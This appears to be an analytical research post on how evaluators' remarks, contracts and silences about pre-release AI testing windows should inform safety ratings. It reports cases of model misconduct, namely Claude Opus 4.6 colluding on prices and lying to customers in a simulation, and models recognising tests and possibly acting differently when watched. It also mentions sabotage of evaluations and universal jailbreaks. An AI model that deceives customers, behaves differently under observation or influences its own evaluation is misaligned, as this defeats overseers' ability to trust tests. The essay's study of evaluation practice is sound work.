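SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, grades AI developers' safety frameworks, which explain how the developers will identify and handle severe risks. FLI's Summer 2025 edition reproduced SaferAI's scores, which were 36% for Anthropic, 34% for OpenAI, 26% for Meta, 22% for Google DeepMind and 19% for xAI. Each score is the average of four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

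The Future of Life Institute noted that this part of its index excluded model cards, another name for system cards. Remarks about testing time appear in system cards and evaluators' reports, so they could not affect these scores. A developer that left its framework unchanged could have cut an evaluator's time from three weeks to three days without losing a point. This limit is reasonable for a rating of written policies, but it means that a high score does not refute a complaint about a particular release. In the 2026 edition, FLI still used SaferAI's indicators and evidence, but its own reviewers did the scoring.

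AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, assesses what developers do to prevent catastrophes. Its post on outside evaluators, discussed earlier, was about METR's access to unreleased models, not the length of testing. FLI uses the site's list of published safety research in a part of its index other than Risk Assessment, so the list does not bring evaluators' remarks into that grade. FLI says Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025, a year before Apollo's three days with Astra became public.

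The Midas Project, a watchdog group, monitors whether AI companies keep their safety commitments. An evaluator's remark about a short testing window is most useful for this when the developer had promised a specific, longer window, which few have done.

### Three scoring rules applied to o3

A rater who wanted to use evaluators' remarks more systematically would need a rule for turning them into points. Three simple rules produce very different rankings of the developers that answered FLI's Summer 2025 survey:

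- **Penalty for remarks:** a developer loses a point each time an evaluator publicly says that its time was short.
- **Comparison with a standard:** the rater divides the longest testing window by the EU's 20 business days, up to a maximum score of 1.
- **Credit for openness:** a developer gets one point for naming its evaluators and another if at least one of them published its own account of the test.

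METR's one remark about a "relatively short time" concerned its testing of OpenAI's o3. METR counted the window as three weeks, or 15 business days. OpenAI gave it as 15 days, which would be about 11 business days if those were consecutive calendar days. OpenAI named its evaluators, and METR published a report. Zhipu AI claimed more than three weeks of testing by evaluators it did not name. xAI reported no outside testing.

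| Rule | OpenAI | Zhipu AI | xAI | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for remarks | -1 | 0 | 0 | Zhipu AI and xAI |
| Comparison with 20 business days | 0.55 to 0.75 | More than 0.75 | 0 | Zhipu AI |
| Credit for openness | 2 | 0 | 0 | OpenAI |

The penalty produces the worst result, because xAI ties for first place even though it let no one test its model. The penalty is also the same for every remark, whether the evaluator missed a minor experiment or could not test for biological weapons at all.

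Comparing testing windows with a standard at least ranks xAI last. But it ranks Zhipu AI first because of a claim that nobody can check, and a developer that exaggerated its answer would rank higher. The comparison also ignores what the evaluator needed to do.

Ratings that credit openness rank OpenAI first and give developers a reason to let evaluators publish complaints. But a developer could give every evaluator a single day, let them all complain publicly, and still get full marks. The rater also has to reward publication, not just permission to publish. Zhipu AI told the Future of Life Institute that its evaluators could publish without its approval, and these stated terms were more generous than OpenAI's for pre-release results.

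A better rule would combine the last two. The rater would score a testing window against the standard only if an evaluator or a dated public record confirmed it, and would give separate credit for openness. OpenAI would then receive 0.55 to 0.75 for time and full marks for openness, xAI would receive nothing, and Zhipu AI's time would count as unknown until someone confirmed it. The rater would use METR's remark to find out what METR had been unable to do, such as trying more advanced scaffolds, and judge how much that mattered, instead of deducting a fixed number of points from OpenAI.

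In that edition, FLI's reviewers gave OpenAI a C for Risk Assessment and failed Zhipu AI and xAI. These grades match the ranking by openness, but the reviewers could have reached them without it, because they also found that Zhipu AI and xAI lacked basic documentation of their own risk assessments.

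## How do contracts and working relationships shape what evaluators say?

An evaluator that tests an unreleased model usually needs the developer's permission to publish its findings. It may also take the developer's money, use the developer's models for free and hope to test its next model. Each of these is a reason to soften or omit a complaint about short testing time. But the evaluator has reasons to overstate the problem too, because a caveat protects its reputation and supports its case for better access.

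### What the contracts restrict

OpenAI's terms are the best documented, because in November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with evaluators. Under one of them, an evaluator may publish research only if the text discloses no confidential information and OpenAI has approved it in writing. Confidential information includes the outputs of non-public models and anything the evaluator discovered by using them.

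The definition of a non-public model includes any version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released by the time the evaluator wants to publish. An evaluator that tested an early checkpoint may therefore still need permission after the launch, because OpenAI never released that version. This could matter for o3, since OpenAI's system card mentions METR testing only earlier checkpoints. But OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so METR's contract may differ.

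Another clause covers information about OpenAI's products, technology and research that the evaluator learns through its work. This probably includes the dates when the evaluator received a model and when it had to stop testing. One excerpt, apparently from a different contract, lifts the restrictions after two years, except those on trade secrets.

OpenAI described the same arrangement in its answers to the Future of Life Institute in 2025. Evaluators need approval to publish results from pre-release testing, but not from independent tests of a released model. An evaluator that ran out of time could therefore finish its tests after the launch and publish those results freely, but it might still need permission to reveal how few days it had before the launch.

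Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information in its reports without the company's consent. Technology companies routinely ask this of firms they work with. But one of Reuters' sources said that what a developer considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risk.

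### What the review is for

The published excerpt does not limit the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse approval. In the accompanying post, OpenAI wrote that it reviews texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, published the same day, METR described a narrower review. It wrote that it had an "informal understanding" with OpenAI that the review concerned confidentiality and intellectual property, and that OpenAI was not approving conclusions about safety.

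The purpose of a developer's review could affect what an evaluator says about time. A developer that checks accuracy could dispute the evaluator's count of the days, and OpenAI and METR did give different figures for o3. One that checks only for secrets would have no reason to dispute the count, though it might still treat the dates as confidential. Neither kind of review should extend to an evaluator's opinion that the time was short, but an evaluator with only an informal understanding would find it hard to enforce that limit if the developer changed its mind.

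There is some evidence that OpenAI has not used its review to hide awkward schedules. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the report still contains the dated log with OpenAI's late warning about a bug. METR also published its remark about o3 when, according to OpenAI, pre-release findings needed prior approval.

OpenAI has more control over the system card. It told the Future of Life Institute that it publishes excerpts that both sides have agreed on or written, but that it has the final say over what goes in. In some cases it writes its own summary of the findings and shows it to the evaluator before release. OpenAI left METR's remark about o3 out of one card but included Apollo Research's remark about GPT-6 Astra in another. A rater who reads only system cards therefore sees only the remarks that the developer chose to keep.

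### METR's notes on independence

METR's reports on recent OpenAI models include a "note on independence" that explains OpenAI's role in the text. These notes and METR's later comments are the most detailed public account of what a developer's review changes in an evaluator's report.

For GPT-5, Sato listed three redactions: details of the checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about METR's interim report to OpenAI. He wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone. The context about the interim report is still relevant to how long OpenAI had to act on the findings.

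METR's notes on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol are almost identical, though seven months apart. In both cases METR worked under an NDA and OpenAI had to approve the post. In the note on Sol, METR wrote that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It also wrote that the review had not led it to change its conclusions, takeaways or tone, or to make any other change it considered problematic.

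Quoting only the legal right makes the report sound censored, while quoting only the assurance overstates METR's freedom to publish. METR was free to publish the parts that rested on public information, but its main conclusion rested partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared privately. Deeper access can give a developer more power over a report because more of the conclusions depend on information the evaluator could not get elsewhere.

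The assurance covers changes that METR made in response to the review, but not any sentences that METR never wrote because it expected an objection.

METR has since acknowledged an influence of this kind. In August 2026, it and Redwood Research reported on the Hugging Face attack. According to Reuters, the two organisations edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, and OpenAI redacted non-public information. The two organisations said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, but that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

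| METR's report | OpenAI's part in the text | Effect, according to METR or its staff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Review, with three kinds of redaction | None on conclusions or tone |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Review and approval | No change to conclusions, takeaways or tone |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Review and approval | No change to conclusions, takeaways or tone |
| Hugging Face attack, with Redwood Research | Feedback and redactions | Changes to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone |

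An accident investigation is more embarrassing for a developer than a routine test, so the pressure may have been unusually strong. But the admission still makes it harder to assume that METR writes its other reports without thinking about future access.

METR's *Updates* describes the September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 as an "independent, predeployment evaluation", while METR's list of reports marks it as a partnership. METR used the same words for its work on Sol, where OpenAI had to approve the text. METR may therefore call an evaluation "independent" even when the developer has a say over publication, so readers have to look for the terms of each evaluation.

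### METR's own rules

METR itself imposes some of the restrictions on its staff. Its confidentiality policy sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. According to METR, facts about unreleased models, including evaluation timelines and the developer's identity, are at the most restricted end. Information about METR's own methods and tasks circulates more widely inside the organisation.

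The policy also tells staff not to base comments about developers on non-public information. They can make specific points supported by public evidence, such as that a developer's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends. Outside official communication, they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has a model capable of a certain task. New staff practise with mock questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

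These rules have a good purpose, since a developer would be unlikely to share an unreleased model with an organisation that leaked. But they mean that a METR researcher who thinks a testing window is too short can't say so publicly while the test is under way, which is the only time public pressure could still delay the release. Outsiders learn about the window from an official report that METR has edited and the developer may have reviewed.

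### Payment and free access

Evaluators differ most in who pays them. METR is funded mainly by donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, so it does not need developers' fees to operate.

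METR accepts free access and what it calls "significant free tokens", which are credits for running models. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer that withdrew them would disrupt all three. METR could buy access to public models instead, but not early access to unreleased ones.

Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, and says it generally asks for a market rate. It refuses work if the payment depends on the outcome. It also takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it excludes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company.

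These rules protect a single result, but the main worry is that an evaluator could lose future work. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator to test five models a year. The fee for the first test is the same whatever the evaluator finds, but an unwelcome report could cost it the other four fees. OpenAI's practice leaves the same gap. The company offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and says that no payment ever depends on the results, but it does not promise to hire the same assessor again.

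Government institutes do not depend on such fees, but they do depend on developers' cooperation. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), OpenAI's agreements with both institutes are voluntary. The British institute had been testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week since May 2025, with access to non-public tools. A government that relies on voluntary agreements has a reason not to embarrass a developer. The British institute also helps fund METR, so two evaluators that a rater might count as separate sources are financially connected.

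The evaluator most entangled with a developer so far is Accenture, a consulting company that Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's staff will work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture could therefore lose much more than an evaluation fee if the relationship worsened. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

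Personal history can also create ties or grievances. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, worked at OpenAI for three years and said in TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* that she had been one of the company's most openly critical employees. Her biography alone doesn't support the conclusion that METR is too close to OpenAI or too hostile to it, though a reader could suspect either.

### Do published complaints understate the problem?

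The argument that evaluators' remarks are understated rests on their need for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform set of rules to rely on. METR and Redwood's statement about the Hugging Face report is stronger evidence than either, because it describes how concern about access affected a particular text.

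Developers' staff may hold back too. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. But if staff are afraid, evaluators will hear less about internal deadlines and unfinished tests, and their remarks will leave out any they haven't heard about.

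On the other hand, an evaluator risks little by saying that its testing time was short, and it may benefit a great deal. If a model later turns out to be dangerous, the evaluator can point to its warning that the tests were brief. METR also has a declared interest in deeper access, since it has published proposals for what developers should let it examine. Asking for more time naturally supports those proposals, even when the extra days would have changed nothing.

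Evaluators have also published harsher criticism than remarks about short testing windows. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) wrote in May that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. It criticised the sample size, wording and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. Anthropic kept working with METR, which reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November and by then had received far more access to the company. Other developers might react differently, but this is evidence against the idea that evaluators can't risk criticising developers.

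Restrictions make complaints rarer, but how much a rater should learn from a published complaint depends on which complaints the restrictions suppress. The table shows how different pressures would change the rates in the earlier invented example, where a quarter of releases are rushed.

| Pressure on the evaluator | Remarks after rushed releases | Remarks after careful releases | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a release with a remark was rushed |
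|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 2 | 40% |
| Developers delete half of all remarks at random | 30% | 15% | 2 | 40% |
| Evaluators withhold two-thirds of their remarks about rushed releases | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 18% |
| Evaluators add a protective remark to half of the reports that would have had none | 80% | 65% | 1.2 | 29% |

If contracts removed half of all complaints at random, each remaining complaint would be as informative as before. But if evaluators stay quiet mainly when the truth would hurt the developer most, the published remarks will be mostly harmless, and a rater who treats them as serious charges will be misled. Remarks that evaluators make to protect themselves are also weaker evidence, because they appear whether or not the release was rushed. So a rater who believes that contracts suppress complaints should expect more short testing windows than the public record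 shows, but should not automatically read each published remark as worse than it sounds.

Several kinds of evidence could separate suppression from self-protection. The most direct would be a comparison of the draft an evaluator sent to the developer with the published text. If remarks about time regularly disappeared between the two, the review would be suppressing them. The comparison would miss anything the evaluator left out of the draft, so it would also help to hear from evaluators when they have less to lose. Under contracts with OpenAI's two-year limit, the restriction on most information about the testing of o3 would end in the spring of 2027. If evaluators then described hurried tests they had never mentioned, their earlier reports would have understated the problem.

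If evaluators made these remarks mainly to protect themselves, they would add a similar caveat to every report, however much time they had. METR's remarks do not quite fit that pattern, because it complained about three weeks with o3 but praised an evaluation of about the same length for GPT-5. A complaint about a particular unfinished test is also harder to explain as self-protection than a general sentence about limited time, since the developer can check it and the evaluator would look foolish if it were false. METR evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models without a developer inviting it or setting its schedule, so the caveats about incomplete elicitation in its reports on them could not be requests for a longer window.

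There is currently better evidence that evaluators understate their complaints than that they exaggerate them. METR and Redwood have acknowledged that concern about access affected the text of an accident report, whereas the case for exaggeration rests only on incentives. But an accident report is not a remark about testing time, and evaluators would be unlikely to admit to padding their caveats. There is no documented case of a developer removing a complaint about a short testing window.

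### More independent terms

METR has already changed some of its practice. It commits to disclosing in its reports any conflict of interest it could not remove, and it opened its *Frontier Risk Report* with a statement about whether redactions had affected its conclusions. It now also publishes its approach to working with AI companies on projects the public might rely on. That approach is more ambitious than the one in its notes on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Sol, where it warned the public not to rely on the evaluations as formal oversight.

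In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence". More than 200 researchers signed the open letter in which evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

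Two people told Reuters that on 5 October, despite the companies' pledges, both were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, partly because they feared that embedded staff might carry secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

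Under Anthropic's terms, the evaluators least known to outsiders would have the least freedom. An established organisation such as METR can also withstand a public quarrel better than a newcomer. A rater should therefore be more cautious about a new evaluator's favourable report until the evaluator has explained who approved it.

By 16 October, Anthropic had given METR employee-level access for six embedded researchers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs called this a real step but doubted that six people could keep up with the volume of documents employees see. METR has since published an assessment, listed on its home page, of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October.

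OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November. Mowshowitz collected the terms for the four evaluators:

| Evaluator | Task | Length | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
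| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by analysing models' internal workings | Not stated | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo will spend the four months studying OpenAI's training, tests and internal use, and it need not finish before a particular launch. The period is therefore not comparable to the three days Apollo had with Astra, and a rater should not record it as a testing window for OpenAI's next model.

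Apollo's publication terms protect complaints better than the terms in the older contract excerpts. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo's reports will also list the questions it could not assess, which gives it an agreed place to disclose that it ran out of time for part of the work.

Mowshowitz objected that the evaluators lack the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. They cannot use OpenAI's internal messaging system, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. The three dismissed researchers also saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

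Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction can keep evidence of haste out of Apollo's reports. For example, an employee might tell Apollo that managers kept a launch date although a safety test was unfinished. If OpenAI refused to confirm this, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but readers might never learn what the employee had said.

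## What can be read from an evaluator's silence?

If no evaluator has complained about a testing window, that is usually weak evidence that the window was long enough. Some releases had no evaluator who could have complained, and evaluators often need permission to publish what they know.

### Five kinds of silence

Sometimes nobody outside the developer tested the model. xAI told FLI in summer 2025 that this was true of its flagship model. Without such an admission, people tend to assume that testing happened. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* disputed the belief that METR had standing access to unreleased models. Before then, readers could have taken METR's silence as reassurance, when METR apparently had no model to test.

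An evaluator can also test a model without publishing the results. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tested models shared by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote a private report for each company. The public report covers the industry as a whole. METR's list of evaluation reports has no entry for any Google or Meta model, so a rater who relied on the list would wrongly conclude that METR had never tested one.

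Other evaluators publish a report but leave out the testing time, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually states how long it worked, so this omission is more noticeable than one by an evaluator that never gives dates. OpenAI's contract probably doesn't explain it, because METR published a dated log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under almost identical terms. METR may have had plenty of time, or may have thought the model's cheating mattered more.

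Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 also gives no testing time for Andon Labs, an evaluator that had the model run a simulated vending-machine business. The omission hardly matters here, because Andon Labs did find bad behaviour. The model colluded with other players on prices and lied to customers about refunds.

An evaluator may test a model but decline to give a verdict on some or all of what it examined, as the UK AI Security Institute did for part of its work on GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards for many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not run the tests it needed "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration". The lack of a complaint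 about the final safeguards is therefore not evidence that they worked.

A company can withdraw from an evaluation before the evaluator publishes anything. There is no documented case of this, but METR's terms for the Frontier Risk Report would have allowed a company to withdraw unnoticed.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

The clearest case of an evaluator withholding a verdict is Apollo Research's work on Opus 4.6. Apollo received two checkpoints, on 24 and 26 January 2026, and Anthropic released the model 12 days after the first. Anthropic did not state when Apollo stopped testing. Miclchen writes that Apollo has indicated its window was shorter than 12 days, but gives no source.

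Apollo co-wrote and endorsed the summary in the system card. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, meaning the model did not flagrantly pursue aims its developer did not intend. But the model often wrote that it thought it was being tested. Apollo believed it could learn little more about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take "a significant amount of time" to develop, so it decided to give no formal assessment "at this stage".

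The summary ends with a warning that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Quoting only the sentence about egregious misalignment would make it seem that the model had passed, when the evaluator had withheld judgement.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz blames the schedule, writing that Apollo's staff "were not given enough time to reach a formal assessment". Anthropic chose the release date, but the summary does not mention Apollo asking for more time or Anthropic refusing it. Apollo may have decided that the experiments were not worth developing for this one model.

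The card's passage about Anthropic's own tests is better evidence of a tight schedule than Apollo's missing verdict, because Anthropic knew its internal timelines. Anthropic wrote that its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for evaluating the model, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". It acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own evaluation, though it did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It also warned that staff might accept code changes they did not fully understand if "development timelines remain compressed".

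Much of Apollo's difficulty came from the testing method. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, as saying that it was becoming harder to distinguish between "genuinely aligned and merely responding to the test". Hobbhahn also said that Apollo was working on measures that would be more reliable when a model recognised a test. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, thought models probably recognised tests because so many tests shared the same wording and components. If he is right, evaluators could fix part of the problem themselves, though this would take time.

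How often a model mentions being evaluated probably depends partly on the test. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.6 over three working days, looking for attempts to sabotage AI safety research. Anthropic reports that the model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions in these tests, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Apollo, by contrast, had observed high levels of such remarks. Different checkpoints might also explain some of the difference.

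When the institute showed Opus 4.6 two conversations and asked which was an evaluation, the model chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. The low figure therefore does not mean that Opus 4.6 was bad at recognising tests, since it may often have recognised one without mentioning it. For this reason, the institute warned that the model might behave differently when it had a real opportunity for sabotage.

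Both evaluators therefore doubted whether their tests could reveal the model's normal behaviour. The institute published findings with a caveat, while Apollo gave no formal assessment. A rater who counted missing assessments would record a problem only for Apollo.

A few more weeks might not have been enough for Apollo to reach a verdict on Opus 4.6. When Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra seven months later, the model's awareness of being tested was still one of Apollo's two reasons for drawing few conclusions from the results. Apollo's silence on Opus 4.6 is therefore mainly evidence about the limits of its method. It counts against Anthropic only to the extent that Anthropic should have waited for better tests, which depends on how dangerous Opus 4.6 might have been and what other evidence Anthropic had.

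Anthropic also deserves some credit for publishing the summary. If it had left Apollo out of the card, outsiders might have assumed that Apollo had never tested the model.

### Releases without a METR report

METR has published more about its testing time than any other evaluator, so raters may notice when it publishes nothing about a major release. The table lists some of the gaps in its evaluation reports as of late November 2026.

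| Release | Related work that METR has published | Known reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | None specific to the model | None |
| GPT-5.5 | None specific to the model | Limited capacity and work on a longer-term assessment, according to OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report | None |
| Google's Gemini models | The Frontier Risk Report, in which Google took part | None |

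METR's list of reports and its updates up to 5 November contain no evaluation of Astra and no explanation for its absence. OpenAI may not have offered access, or METR may have declined it. METR may also have tested the model but not finished the work, or not received permission to publish. Because METR treats evaluation timelines and developers' identities as highly confidential, its public silence might look the same in all of these cases.

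A complete break between METR and OpenAI is unlikely, because METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring in October and OpenAI signed a new agreement with it in November. A staff shortage is a more plausible reason for the lack of a report on Astra. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Beth Barnes said METR had been struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, but she was not explaining the missing report.

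The reason for the gap in reporting on GPT-5.5 is public only because OpenAI included it in its answers to FLI's survey. Whenever an established evaluator does not report on a major release, raters could ask both the evaluator and the developer why.

The entry for Opus 4.6 shows how a narrow search can mislead. On 12 March 2026, five weeks after the model's release, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on its sabotage risk. METR was examining Anthropic's reasoning about the model, but the review was not a pre-release test and had no testing window.

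### The terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's pilot assessment in early 2026 covered AI agents that companies were using internally, whether or not they planned to release them. The four companies shared their models, the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

Participants could leave without public notice at any time before they approved the use of their non-public information. METR acknowledged that this let a company withdraw partway through for any reason. The report names the four participants that stayed, so readers can't tell from those names whether any others left.

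Suppose six companies had joined such a pilot, and the two with the worst private findings had left. Readers would see a report on the remaining four and might take it as typical of the industry. They could not correct for the missing two, because they would not know that six had started.

When companies can withdraw without an announcement, readers may also suspect a company that did nothing wrong. METR lists Amazon among the companies it has worked with to pilot risk assessments, but the report for February and March does not name Amazon. There is no evidence that Amazon withdrew. It may have joined the second exercise, which ran from August to October, or worked with METR on another pilot. If METR had announced all withdrawals, readers would know whether Amazon had withdrawn.

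METR gave companies the option to withdraw privately because it depends on good working relationships with them. A rule that made every withdrawal public might have stopped some companies from joining, and outsiders might not have learned that those companies had refused METR's invitation.

Participants could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR marked a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it called subjective. Companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text. The report says at the start that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. A rater with a different question might still have needed some of the missing details.

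METR had a "relatively high bar" for challenging redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It mentioned this decision while explaining how its need for good relationships had affected the work, though careful writers often drop claims they can't defend. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on safety or capabilities. A rater ranking the four companies therefore can't count a lack of criticism in a company's favour.

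The terms were still an improvement in some ways. Companies had no right to approve the public report, although METR needed their approval to disclose their non-public information. They received a draft a week before planned publication, and METR made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR said it stood by its conclusions and called for clearer standards on what future assessments should disclose. Because METR published the terms, readers at least know which kinds of silence to allow for.

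### When does silence mean bad news?

Economists have studied a similar problem with sellers who know more about their products than buyers do. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate papers that a buyer should assume the worst of a seller who stays silent. Their argument assumes that the seller has the information, the buyer knows this, and the seller can prove it at no cost.

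If five developers give evaluators windows of one, two, three, four and five weeks and none publishes its figure, a rater will assume the average of three weeks for each. The developers that gave four and five weeks then gain by publishing proof. The average among the silent developers falls to two weeks, so the developer that gave three weeks publishes too. The average then falls to one and a half weeks, and the developer that gave two weeks also publishes. Only the developer that gave one week has no reason to publish, and the rater can work out its window from its silence.

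Ronald Dye showed in 1985 why a buyer can't always take a seller's silence as a sign of bad news. If the buyer can't tell whether the seller has any information to disclose, a seller with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one who has nothing to report. The same thing happens if some sellers have information but can't release it.

The example can be extended with five more developers that have the same range of windows but whose contracts forbid them from giving dates. The rater does not know which developers these are. If everyone is silent, the rater's estimate is again three weeks. The developers with four and five weeks that are free to publish do so, which lowers the average for the other eight to about 2.6 weeks. The free developer with three weeks then publishes too, and the average for the remaining seven is still about 2.6. The free developers with one and two weeks look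 better if they stay silent, so they do, and the rater can't distinguish them from the five with restrictive contracts.

Dye's version is closer to AI testing, where outsiders often don't know whether an evaluation took place or what the contract allowed. Disclosure can also harm the developer. In November 2026, METR's report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was published with heavy redactions by the company. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that they also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates.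 A developer with nothing embarrassing to hide could have made the same choice, although an outsider can't verify the motive.

These arguments apply better to developers than to evaluators. A developer gains when people believe its testing was thorough, so it has a reason to disclose a long testing window. An evaluator has much less to gain from saying it had enough time, and its silence may mean that the evaluation went well.

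### How far should silence lower an estimate?

An example with invented numbers shows how much the meaning of an evaluator's silence depends on the rules for publication. Suppose 300 of 1,000 testing windows were inadequate, so a rater starts with a 30% estimate that any given window was inadequate. Developers allow evaluators to publish 60% of the time. When evaluators are allowed to publish, they complain about 50% of the inadequate windows and 10% of the adequate ones.

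The rater would then see complaints about 90 inadequate windows (300 × 0.6 × 0.5) and 42 adequate ones (700 × 0.6 × 0.1). That leaves silence about 210 inadequate windows and 658 adequate ones:

chance that a window was inadequate, given silence = 210 / (210 + 658) = 24%

Silence therefore lowers the estimate only from 30% to 24%. Suppose instead that a law requires evaluators to report whether they had enough time, and that they complain about 95% of the inadequate windows and still 10% of the adequate ones. They would then not complain about 15 inadequate windows and 630 adequate ones, so silence would lower the estimate to about 2%.

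The mandatory system always allows evaluators to publish and makes them much more likely to complain about an inadequate window. The table shows the effect of each change alone. In every row, evaluators who are free to publish complain about 10% of adequate windows.

| Publication allowed | Complaints about inadequate windows when allowed | Chance that the window was inadequate, given silence |
|---|---|---|
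| 60% | 50% | 24% |
| 100% | 50% | 19% |
| 60% | 95% | 16% |
| 100% | 95% | 2% |

A rule can make evaluators' silence reassuring only if it addresses both their fear of losing access and developers' power to block publication. If evaluators are free to publish but fear losing access, many inadequate testing windows will still go unreported. The result is similar if evaluators are willing to be candid but developers can block publication.

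The first row may even be too optimistic, because it assumes that developers block publication equally often after adequate and inadequate windows. If they instead allow publication after 30% of the inadequate windows and 90% of the adequate ones, silence lowers the estimate only to about 29%, so the rater learns almost nothing from it.

All of these figures apply only if an evaluation took place. If a rater doesn't know whether anyone tested the model, silence is even weaker evidence.

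### What California's law requires

California's SB 53, the AI safety law that a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. The report must include a summary of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. The developer can redact trade secrets and some other sensitive information, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow.

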